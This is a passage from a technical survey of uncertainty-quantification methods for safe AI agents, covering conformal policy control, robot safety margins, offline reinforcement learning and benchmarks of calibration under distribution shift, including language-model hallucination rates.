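The first main experiment tested a related method that chooses a threshold but doesn't control a policy. The method removed claims from GPT-3.5's answers to medical questions if their confidence scores fell below the threshold. The loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. A higher threshold can raise this share if it removes proportionally more true claims than false ones, and ordinary conformal risk control can't handle a loss that can both rise and fall as the threshold increases. Over 25 random splits of the data, the average share of false claims stayed at or below every target. The method also kept at least as many true claims as the competing methods.

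In the second experiment, a model chose which records to learn from next in three datasets, on robot-arm movements, aircraft-wing noise and healthcare use. Prinster and colleagues declared some records off-limits and allowed violations in at most 20% of choices. Conformal policy control kept violations within this limit while the model's prediction error fell. In some cases the final error was lower than without a limit.

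The third experiment imitated protein design. A language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols, some of which broke the problem's rules and were worthless. Without a limit, the share of invalid proposals soon passed 80%. Conformal policy control held the share to the chosen limits, and limits above 60% gave slightly better final sequences than no limit, probably because the search wasted fewer evaluations. A limit that high may suit cheap laboratory tests, but it is far too loose for an agent that must avoid serious harm.

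If B is 1 and the weights are equal, a limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 recorded cases, the same number as for conformal sets. With exactly 999, none of the cases can involve any harm. Like coverage, the limit holds only on average over situations.

The method has three other requirements:

- **A known safe policy.** Its true rate of harm must be at most α. It must also take every action at least occasionally, because the cap rules out any action that the safe policy never takes.
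- **A stationary environment.** The mix of situations and the results of actions must stay the same. If the agent's actions affect which situations come next, engineers could treat a whole sequence of actions as one, but the ratios multiply. A ratio of 2 at each step becomes 1,024 after ten steps.
- **Computable action probabilities.** A language model provides them for any text it might write. Where they have to be estimated, the estimation error weakens the guarantee.

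### Limiting the shift from each update

Control engineers have a different starting point. Their controllers are often deterministic, with no action probabilities to compare, but they know something about how smoothly the system responds to its controls. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use this knowledge to recalibrate a robot's safety margin in rounds. In each round, the robot makes many runs with its current margin r_old. The engineers record the largest model error in each run and take a high quantile q of these errors. The next margin must satisfy

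r_new ≥ q + κ·|r_new − r_old|

where κ limits how much the largest error in a run can grow per unit of change in the margin. If the old margin is 3, q is 2 and κ is 0.3, the new margin is 2.23 instead of 2. If q is 4, the new margin is 4.43. The extra allowance covers the shift that the update itself causes, so the new margin is valid before the robot has made any runs with it. The theorem gives this validity with a chosen confidence over the calibration data. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also showed that the margins settle close to a stable value if κ is below one third.

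In a simulated maze with 17 round obstacles and a target coverage of 90%, the method's margin fell from 2.75 to about 2.38 within roughly two rounds, and actual coverage was 99.8%. A margin calibrated only once covered 66.8% of runs, and one recalibrated each round without the extra allowance covered 87.2%. But the robot avoided every obstacle under all three methods, so the higher coverage did not improve safety in this test. In theory, the allowance can become enormous, because the formula for κ grows exponentially with the length of a run.

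Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the approach to teams of robots. In one simulation, three light and three heavy drones carried a load together, and each class of drone had its own margin for errors in the force it applied. κ was 0.11 for the light drones and 0.32 for the heavy ones. After five rounds of 500 missions, coverage was 99.93% for the light drones and 96.11% for the heavy ones, again above a target of 90%. Both margins started at 1.5 newtons. The light drones' margin fell to 0.16, while the heavy drones' fell only to 1.48. If no new margins satisfy the condition, the team returns to its initial ones. This fallback, like conformal policy control, requires a starting point that already meets the target.

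### Calibrating by region

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming*, study a car that predicts how pedestrians will move. Pedestrians react to the car, so every change to its plan changes the behaviour it is trying to predict. Wang and colleagues divide the possible inputs, which include the positions of car and pedestrian and the car's planned controls, into regions and calibrate a separate margin for each. Because the margins are separate, it doesn't matter if a new policy visits some regions more often than the old one did.

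The mix of cases within a region can still change. To allow for this, Wang and colleagues assume that the distribution of prediction errors changes gradually, by at most L per unit of distance between inputs (measured in total variation). For a region of diameter Δ and a permitted error rate γ, they calibrate for a coverage of

1 − γ + L·Δ

With a permitted error rate of 10%, L = 0.02 and a diameter of 3, the method calibrates for 96% instead of 90%. At a diameter of 5, the allowance uses up the whole error rate and the theorem no longer applies. Smaller regions need a smaller allowance but more data. With eight-dimensional inputs, halving the width of every region multiplies the number of regions by 256, and each region needs at least 24 calibration cases for 96% coverage.

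The assumption of gradual change fails where a pedestrian suddenly goes from waiting to crossing. Wang and colleagues suggest using a large L in such places, which makes the car more cautious. In their simulations, more than 99.5% of drives succeeded, and the car kept a higher average speed than under the rival methods. These results are evidence that the margins did not severely hamper the car in this setting.

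However, the theorem doesn't fully account for selection, because its guarantee for each region doesn't correct for choosing the region based on the calibration data. The car's planner makes a plan with fixed margins, looks up the margins for the region containing that plan, and plans again. A planner that searches for a fast route will tend to choose regions with small margins, some of which will be small only by chance.

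### Conformal scaling of ensemble pessimism

Offline reinforcement learning has the same loop, with no chance to recalibrate on new cases. *UNIQ* uses conformal calibration here for the more modest purpose of putting an ensemble's disagreement on a common scale, since a disagreement of 2 may be large in a task with small rewards and negligible in one with large rewards.

The method sets aside 20% of the recorded steps. For each one, it measures how far the ensemble's average value estimate V is from being consistent with what happened next:

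score = |r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)|

Here, r is the reward, s and s′ are the states before and after the step, and γ is the discount factor. The method takes a high quantile q̂ of these scores and divides the ensemble's disagreement σ(s) by it. If q̂ is 4, a disagreement of 2 gives a ratio of 0.5, and a disagreement of 8 gives 2. When the ratio is low, the agent values a state by the better actions recorded there. As the ratio rises, the estimate moves toward the average value of the recorded actions. The agent also subtracts κσ(s) from the values it uses as training targets, where κ here sets the strength of the penalty.

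On nine datasets from simulated walking and running robots, *UNIQ* scored 85.2 on average, compared with 81.6 for IQL, the method it builds on. The diversified ensemble of An and colleagues scored 92.9, but by *UNIQ*'s estimate it needs about ten times as much memory.

A test on four of the datasets suggests that the scaling matters. Without it, the average score fell from 59.4 to 45.2, mostly because the score on one Hopper dataset dropped from 59.3 to 16.1. But each variant was trained only once, and the full method scored 101.6 on that dataset in the main results, so chance may account for part of the difference. Even with calibration, the penalty still needed tuning. On the Hopper dataset, the full method used κ = 0, which switches the penalty off, and setting κ to 1 cut the score to 13.7.

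In this method, the conformal theorem guarantees only that if engineers draw a fresh step from the same recorded data and leave the value networks unchanged, its score will be below q̂ with the chosen probability. This guarantee doesn't extend to the trained policy, for three reasons. The networks keep changing after each calibration, and *UNIQ* notes that coverage holds only at calibration time. The trained policy also visits states in different proportions from the recorded data. Finally, the agent's caution depends on σ(s), for which the theorem gives no bound. *UNIQ* describes q̂ as a scale factor, not a guarantee for each state.

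Even a valid bound on the scores would not bound the error in the values. Suppose the ensemble overestimates every state by 10 and γ is 0.99. The overestimate almost cancels between V(s) and γ·V(s′), changing each score by at most 0.1, so the held-out steps would look almost perfectly consistent even though every value was wrong by 10. The theory of Jin and colleagues requires a penalty that covers the errors for all states and actions at once, and the calibration step does not establish this. The case for *UNIQ* therefore rests on its benchmark results.

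## The methods compared under distribution shift and at large scale

The methods' developers ran most of the tests and chose the datasets and settings, so the results are hard to compare across methods. A few studies have run several methods on the same data, but none includes gated linear networks or epistemic neural networks. No agent chooses the inputs in these studies, so they measure how reliable uncertainty estimates remain when the inputs change for other reasons.

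### Intervals beyond the training range

In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. Each method had to produce intervals that contain the true value 95% of the time. For each dataset, they chose a variable along which engineers might extrapolate, such as the age of concrete, the temperature outside a power plant or the speed of a ship.

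They then tested every method at three levels of shift. The first used a random split into training and test cases. The second, a soft shift, made high values rare in training but not absent. On most datasets, a case one standard deviation above the average had an 18% chance of joining the training pool, compared with 82% for a case one standard deviation below. In the third, a hard shift, the training data contained little or nothing like the test cases. On five datasets, the test values were higher than any in training. On the other two, the test cases came from different conditions: jet engines with a kind of fault absent from training, and winter readings from an air-quality sensor whose model was trained on earlier months.

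The table shows coverage for six of the methods. The last column shows the average interval width under hard shift, as a share of the full range of outcomes.

| Method | Familiar data | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst subgroup | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 56% |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 41% |
| Bayesian neural network | 96% | 90% | 81% | 54% | 29% |
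| Conformal, constant margin | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 22% |
| Conformal, margin scaled by a Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 67% |
| Conformal, reweighted (answered cases only) | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88% | 36% |

Among the methods that always gave an interval, coverage under hard shift ranged from 40% to 75%. The kind of shift mattered more than the method. Coverage averaged 46% on the five datasets that required extrapolation and 81% on the two with changed conditions. When Lawal and colleagues scored interval width and misses together, they found no systematic difference between the methods because the ranking varied so much between datasets. A test on seven datasets could have missed a moderate difference.

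The heating dataset shows how the methods go wrong. The models learned from buildings with glazing ratios of up to 25% and then predicted the heating needs of buildings at 40%, where the true average was 25.4 kilowatt-hours per square metre. A conformal method built on decision trees predicted 22.8, the value it had learned for 25% glazing, because a tree's output stays constant beyond its last split. It set its interval widths using buildings on which the trees were accurate, and only 4% of the intervals contained the true value. The deep ensemble continued the upward trend and predicted 24.5. The Gaussian process moved back towards its prior mean and predicted 21.9, but with a wider interval.

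A Gaussian process's intervals widen at a rate that depends on its kernel, the formula for how similar two inputs are. With the default kernel, the intervals for a ship's engine contained every true value but were twice as wide as the whole range of outcomes. Choosing kernels on validation data lowered coverage to 80% on the engine data but raised it from 8% to 48% on the heating data. Across all the methods that Lawal and colleagues tuned, improvement on validation data predicted improvement on familiar test data (rank correlation 0.33) and under soft shift (0.40), but not under hard shift (0.04). An engineer who sets an agent's penalty by validation on familiar data should likewise not expect improvement there to predict improvement under hard shift.

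The deep ensemble's intervals were too narrow, but they tended to be wider where its errors were larger. Under hard shift, the rank correlation between width and error had a median of 0.65 across the datasets. An agent that always hands the most uncertain tenth of its cases to a person could use the widths to rank them, but an agent that relies on the 95% intervals would be badly overconfident. Lawal and colleagues did not test whether rescaling the widths on training data would correct the narrow intervals.

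They also found that coverage can fall without any distribution shift. Each jet engine supplied many rows of data, one per flight cycle. A calibration set made by randomly sampling rows included engines on which the underlying model had trained, and the model's errors were smaller on those engines than on new ones. Coverage on new engines was 2 to 6 percentage points lower than with calibration on whole engines, and up to 12 points lower for the worst-covered stage of engine life. The same could happen with repeated records of one patient.

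### Scoring a method that can decline to answer

The reweighted conformal method in the last row of the table returns an infinite interval, effectively abstaining, when too few calibration cases resemble the new input. Under hard shift it abstained on 85% of cases on average, and on 98% in the five datasets that required extrapolation.

A single coverage figure can't describe such a method. On the concrete data, it answered only 3% of the cases, and 67% of those intervals contained the true strength. Its overall coverage is 99% if refusals count as successes, because an infinite interval always contains the truth, and 2% if they count as failures. Neither figure shows that the method rarely answers and that a third of its answers are wrong. Lawal and colleagues therefore report the share of cases answered and the coverage on those cases separately. When an agent uses such a method, someone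 else has to decide the cases it refuses.

The number of refusals depends on the effective sample size of the calibration set:

effective size = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

where w_i is the weight of calibration case i. A hundred cases with equal weights have an effective size of 100. If one of them has a weight of 100 and the other 99 have a weight of 1, the effective size is about 4. A 95% interval needs at least 19 equally weighted cases, so a method with fewer effective cases will often have to decline. Under soft shift, the method declined 76% of cases on a dataset with an effective size of 7, but at most 1% where the size was above 120.

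Better estimates of the weights would not have helped. Lawal and colleagues knew the exact weights for six datasets under soft shift, and the method declined slightly more often with these than with estimated weights (28% of cases against 26%).

The method also can't detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. The engines with the new fault gave sensor readings similar to the old ones, so the method answered 63% of those cases. Its coverage on those cases was 97%, though this wasn't guaranteed.

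Three of the seven datasets come from simulators, and every model was trained on at most 3,000 rows. The exact percentages may not carry over to larger models, but the failure to extrapolate should, because no amount of data from one region determines what happens in another.

### Deferral and detection on photographs

The November 2026 benchmark in *probly* covers 23 methods for image classifiers, including two kinds of Bayesian last layer. It tests two uses of an uncertainty score, deferral and detection. For deferral, the classifier sets aside its most uncertain images, and the benchmark measures its accuracy on the rest, averaged over every fraction it might set aside. For detection, the benchmark measures the AUROC for separating ImageNet images from photographs of other things. These photographs are either "near", showing objects similar to ImageNet's classes, or "far", showing textures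 and wildlife.

| Method (ImageNet) | Deferral | Detection, near | Detection, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| Variational last layer | 0.917 | 0.683 | 0.708 |
| SNGP | 0.892 | 0.752 | 0.767 |

The ensemble was the best of the 23 at deferral, but it beat an ordinary network by less than one percentage point. Its advantage was clearer on far images. Two methods that treat the ensemble's predictions as a set of possible distributions, instead of averaging them, did slightly better at detection, scoring 0.800 on near images and up to 0.828 on far ones.

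The variational last layer was worse than the ordinary network at detecting foreign images, as it was on CIFAR-10 (0.861 against 0.912 for far images). In Harrison and colleagues' own test, the layer did better than the ordinary network, but they scored images by the top class probability, whereas *probly* uses each method's epistemic uncertainty. The most likely explanation is that training with a variational layer improves the class probabilities, while the variance of its weights is a poor guide to unfamiliar inputs. This is still a guess, because the two studies also used different networks and images.

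The benchmark also measured how accurate a network became when each method chose which cases people should label next, a test relevant to agents that ask for help. On one synthetic tabular dataset, choosing the cases with the highest epistemic uncertainty in a deep ensemble gave an average accuracy of 78.3%, while choosing cases at random for an ordinary network gave 87.5%. On CIFAR-10 the ensemble did best, but mostly because it was already the more accurate predictor. Asking about the cases a model finds most uncertain is therefore not always the fastest way to improve it.

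*probly* also checked the coverage of conformal sets on individual images. It used images labelled by several experts and took the share of experts who chose each label as a proxy for that label's true probability. On microscope images of mouse bone, four conformal scores each had average coverage close to the 90% target, but only 74% to 79% of the individual sets reached 90%.

The deferral test used only familiar images, and the detection test used only images with no correct label. Neither test covers images whose classes are known but whose appearance has changed.

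### Satellite images under cloud

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested that case in *Beyond Accuracy*. They trained a linear final layer on each of 16 fixed backbones, eight pretrained on satellite or aerial images and seven on ordinary photographs, for four classification tasks. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity.

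Average accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 34% at the third level of cloud and 15% at the fifth, while confidence fell much less. At the third level, calibration error rose from roughly 0.04 to 0.40 for the satellite backbones and to 0.24 for the others. The backbones' calibration ranking on clear images barely predicted their ranking under cloud (rank correlation 0.07).

Lehmann and colleagues tried three remedies:

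- Temperature scaling, fitted on clear images, did nothing for the shifted ones. At the third level of cloud, the calibration error went from 0.400 to 0.403 for the satellite backbones and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the others.
- Ensembles of five final layers helped partly. For one backbone, they lowered the error by 0.026 at the third level but raised it by 0.027 at the fifth.
- A Gaussian-process head roughly halved the error under severe cloud, at similar accuracy. On clear images it tripled the error, from 0.036 to 0.108.

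The second result is weak evidence about deep ensembles, because their members have separate backbones and so differ from one another more than five linear layers on a shared backbone do.

The Gaussian-process head had a linear kernel, which makes it a form of Bayesian last layer. It did perform better on cloudy images, but a head that lowered its confidence on every image would produce the same pattern, so the result is not evidence that the head identified cloudy images as unfamiliar.

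Deferral also stopped helping. On clear images, removing the least confident 10% of an ordinary head's predictions raised accuracy. This gain shrank to zero as the corruption got worse, and it turned slightly negative for the most overconfident backbones.

A possible reason is that the features of some backbones barely change when images are corrupted. On a scale where 1 means that corruption leaves the arrangement of the images' features unchanged, the satellite backbones scored about 0.82 and the photographic ones 0.61. The satellite backbones also made more errors with a confidence above 90% on images whose features had moved unusually far (14% of images against 6%). This resembles a mild form of feature collapse. But one satellite backbone, Panopticon, had equally stable features and was the least overconfident, so stability alone can't be the cause. The two groups also differ in architecture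 and size, all the corruptions were artificial, and the backbones were not fine-tuned.

### Whether scale helps

Scale can mean more parameters, more pretraining data or longer training, and these don't have the same effect on calibration.

The best evidence that scale improves calibration concerns pretraining. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks with natural shifts, such as a new scanner for mammograms, a different stain for tissue samples, or wildlife cameras in new places. Classifiers that started from large pretrained models were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted images. Based on a further test, they attributed the improvement to the pretraining rather than to the larger number of parameters.

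Ensembles of three classifiers improved calibration further, and pretrained ensembles had the best results overall. Temperature scaling each member before averaging gave better calibration under shift, while scaling the averaged prediction gave better calibration on familiar images for several tasks. Roschewitz and colleagues combined classifiers with different architectures or pretraining, so their members probably differed more than five copies of one network would.

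For single classifiers, adding a few unrelated pictures of textures such as fabric or stone to the calibration set improved calibration under shift more than any other correction. This worked even for medical scans, but on several tasks it worsened calibration on familiar images. With ensembles, it often worsened calibration under shift too.

Correcting a classifier's confidence on familiar data can also make that confidence less accurate on shifted data. The newer pretrained classifiers that Hekler and colleagues tested were underconfident on familiar images, so temperature scaling raised their confidence. Suppose a classifier is right 86% of the time on familiar images with an average confidence of 77%, and temperature scaling raises that confidence to 86%. If accuracy drops to 60% on corrupted images, the original confidence might drop to 62%, which is nearly right, while the corrected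 confidence might drop only to 72%.

Temperature scaling raised the calibration error of EVA, one of the newer models, by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two highest levels of corruption. Every correction that Hekler and colleagues tried also worsened EVA's calibration on new photographs collected in the same way as the original ones. For ConvNeXt, correction improved calibration on those photographs but worsened it on images selected for being hard to classify. Two older models, a ResNet and a vision transformer, improved on both sets.

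The newer models' robustness did not carry over to medical images. After Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ConvNeXt and a similar model, BEiT, on images of skin lesions, corruption raised the models' calibration error along with their error rate, as it does for older networks. The group concludes that the robustness came from pretraining on huge numbers of images similar to the test images. Pretraining on similar images is not enough by itself, though, since Lehmann's satellite backbones had it and were more overconfident than the rest.

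Longer training tends to worsen calibration. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked two image classifiers during training and the language model Llama3-8B during fine-tuning. Calibration error fell to its minimum early and then rose, while accuracy improved only a little. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the minimum came at about the 60th of 200 passes through the data. These measurements used only familiar data, without distribution shift.

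### How often language models guess

The largest models in use are language models, and the public evidence on them is of a different kind. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in which a model may decline to answer. The test's "hallucination rate" is how often a model guessed instead of declining, among the questions it did not answer correctly. In September 2026, at the highest effort setting, the rate was 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

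Rates vary widely between models. Artificial Analysis gives 0% for two older Anthropic models, Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.1 Opus, and 25% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, so a newer or more capable model doesn't necessarily guess less.

A model can reach a rate of zero by never answering, so zero is not the ideal. The overall index that Artificial Analysis computes from the test rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise refusals. It is zero when right and wrong answers are equally common. If a right answer counts +1 and a wrong one −1, guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. A perfectly calibrated model that answered in all such cases would still be wrong on 30% of the answers it gave with 70% confidence.

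These figures describe whole products. A low rate may come from training the model to decline, from instructions its developers add, or from the model's better knowledge of its own limits. The test can't separate these causes, so a low rate is not evidence for or against any of the five methods.

### When better Bayesian inference makes predictions worse

Several of the five methods approximate a full Bayesian calculation over a network's weights. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found that a more exact version of this calculation held up worse under shift than conventional training. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that comes close to the exact posterior but takes hours on several powerful chips even for small networks. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the Bayesian average was more accurate than a single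 conventionally trained network by more than 5 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the single network.

The MNIST images of handwritten digits give the simplest example of the mechanism. Their corner pixels are always black, with a value of zero, so the first-layer weights that multiply them have no effect on any training prediction. The data therefore provide no information about these weights, and their posterior distribution is the same as their prior. Every sampled network has random weights there, and if noise brightens the corners of a test image, those weights feed random numbers into the rest of the network.

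Averaging over many samples doesn't cancel the effect. Suppose a hidden unit outputs its input when it is positive and zero otherwise, and a clean image gives it an input of 1. Noise then raises 100 corner pixels to 0.5, and each of their weights has a prior standard deviation of 1. Across samples, the unit's input still averages 1 but has a standard deviation of 5. Because the unit replaces negative inputs with zero, its average output rises from 1 to about 2.5.

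Conventional training avoids this by penalising large weights. The weights on the black pixels contribute nothing to accuracy, so the penalty pushes them to zero, and noise in those pixels doesn't affect the network's predictions. A deep ensemble has the same protection because it averages several such networks.

Constant pixels are a special case. Izmailov and colleagues proved that the same thing happens whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant throughout the training data, for example when two neighbouring pixels always have the same value. The Bayesian networks did worst on noise, which tends to break such patterns, while rotating or shifting the image tends to preserve them. A prior that gives little variance to the weights in these constant directions made the networks more robust, though not to every kind of corruption.

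Bayesian last layers for regression avoid the problem because their output is linear in the uncertain weights. Weights with a mean of zero therefore leave the mean prediction unchanged and only raise the predictive variance, which is what a cautious agent needs. This protects only the final layer, and the backbone must still pass the unfamiliar signal to it.

The experiments mainly measured accuracy, but an agent needs to know how much the networks disagree as well as their average prediction. Random weights on the corner pixels also make the sampled networks disagree about the noisy image, which is a legitimate warning that the image is unlike the training data. The weight penalty that protects an ensemble's average sets those weights to zero in every member, which removes this source of disagreement. In Young's linear analysis of ensembles, the members disagreed about an untried drug only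 because their random starting weights survived training. An engineer who adds a weight penalty to make predictions steadier may therefore lose some of the disagreement that warns of unfamiliar inputs.

### The five methods side by side

In the table, "no evidence" marks a point that neither the method's developers nor the benchmarks tested directly.

| | Gated linear networks | Deep ensembles | Bayesian last layers | Epistemic neural networks | Conformal methods |
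|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of uncertainty | Count of similar past inputs | Disagreement between separately trained networks | Distribution over the final weights | Variation with a random index | Errors on held-out cases |
| Added cost | Very low, but replaces the ordinary network | One full network per member | Low: one backbone pass and a matrix calculation | Low: one backbone pass and a small extra network | Very low, but needs labelled calibration cases |
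| Largest demonstrated scale | Digit images of 784 pixels | Reward models from separately pretrained language models | Fixed features of a 175-billion-parameter language model | Reward model with nine billion parameters | Outputs of large language models, including GPT-3.5 |
| Evidence under shift | No evidence | 95% intervals covered 60% under hard shift, but ranked errors fairly well | Mixed: halved calibration error under heavy cloud, tripled it on clear images | Better joint predictions on altered images; confidence barely separated unknown objects | 95% intervals covered 48% to 75% under hard shift; reweighting led to mostly refusals |
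| Use for caution | No evidence: the one project was unfinished | Penalties improved offline reinforcement learning; little gain for reward models | Deferral cut errors on medical records | Worked in small control tasks, no better than an ensemble | Robots asked for help and met their targets for correct plans |
| Documented failure | Counts stay high for inputs far outside the data | No warning when all members share an error | Feature collapse hides unfamiliar inputs | Predictions can agree in gaps between the data | Guarantee lapses when the agent's actions change the data |
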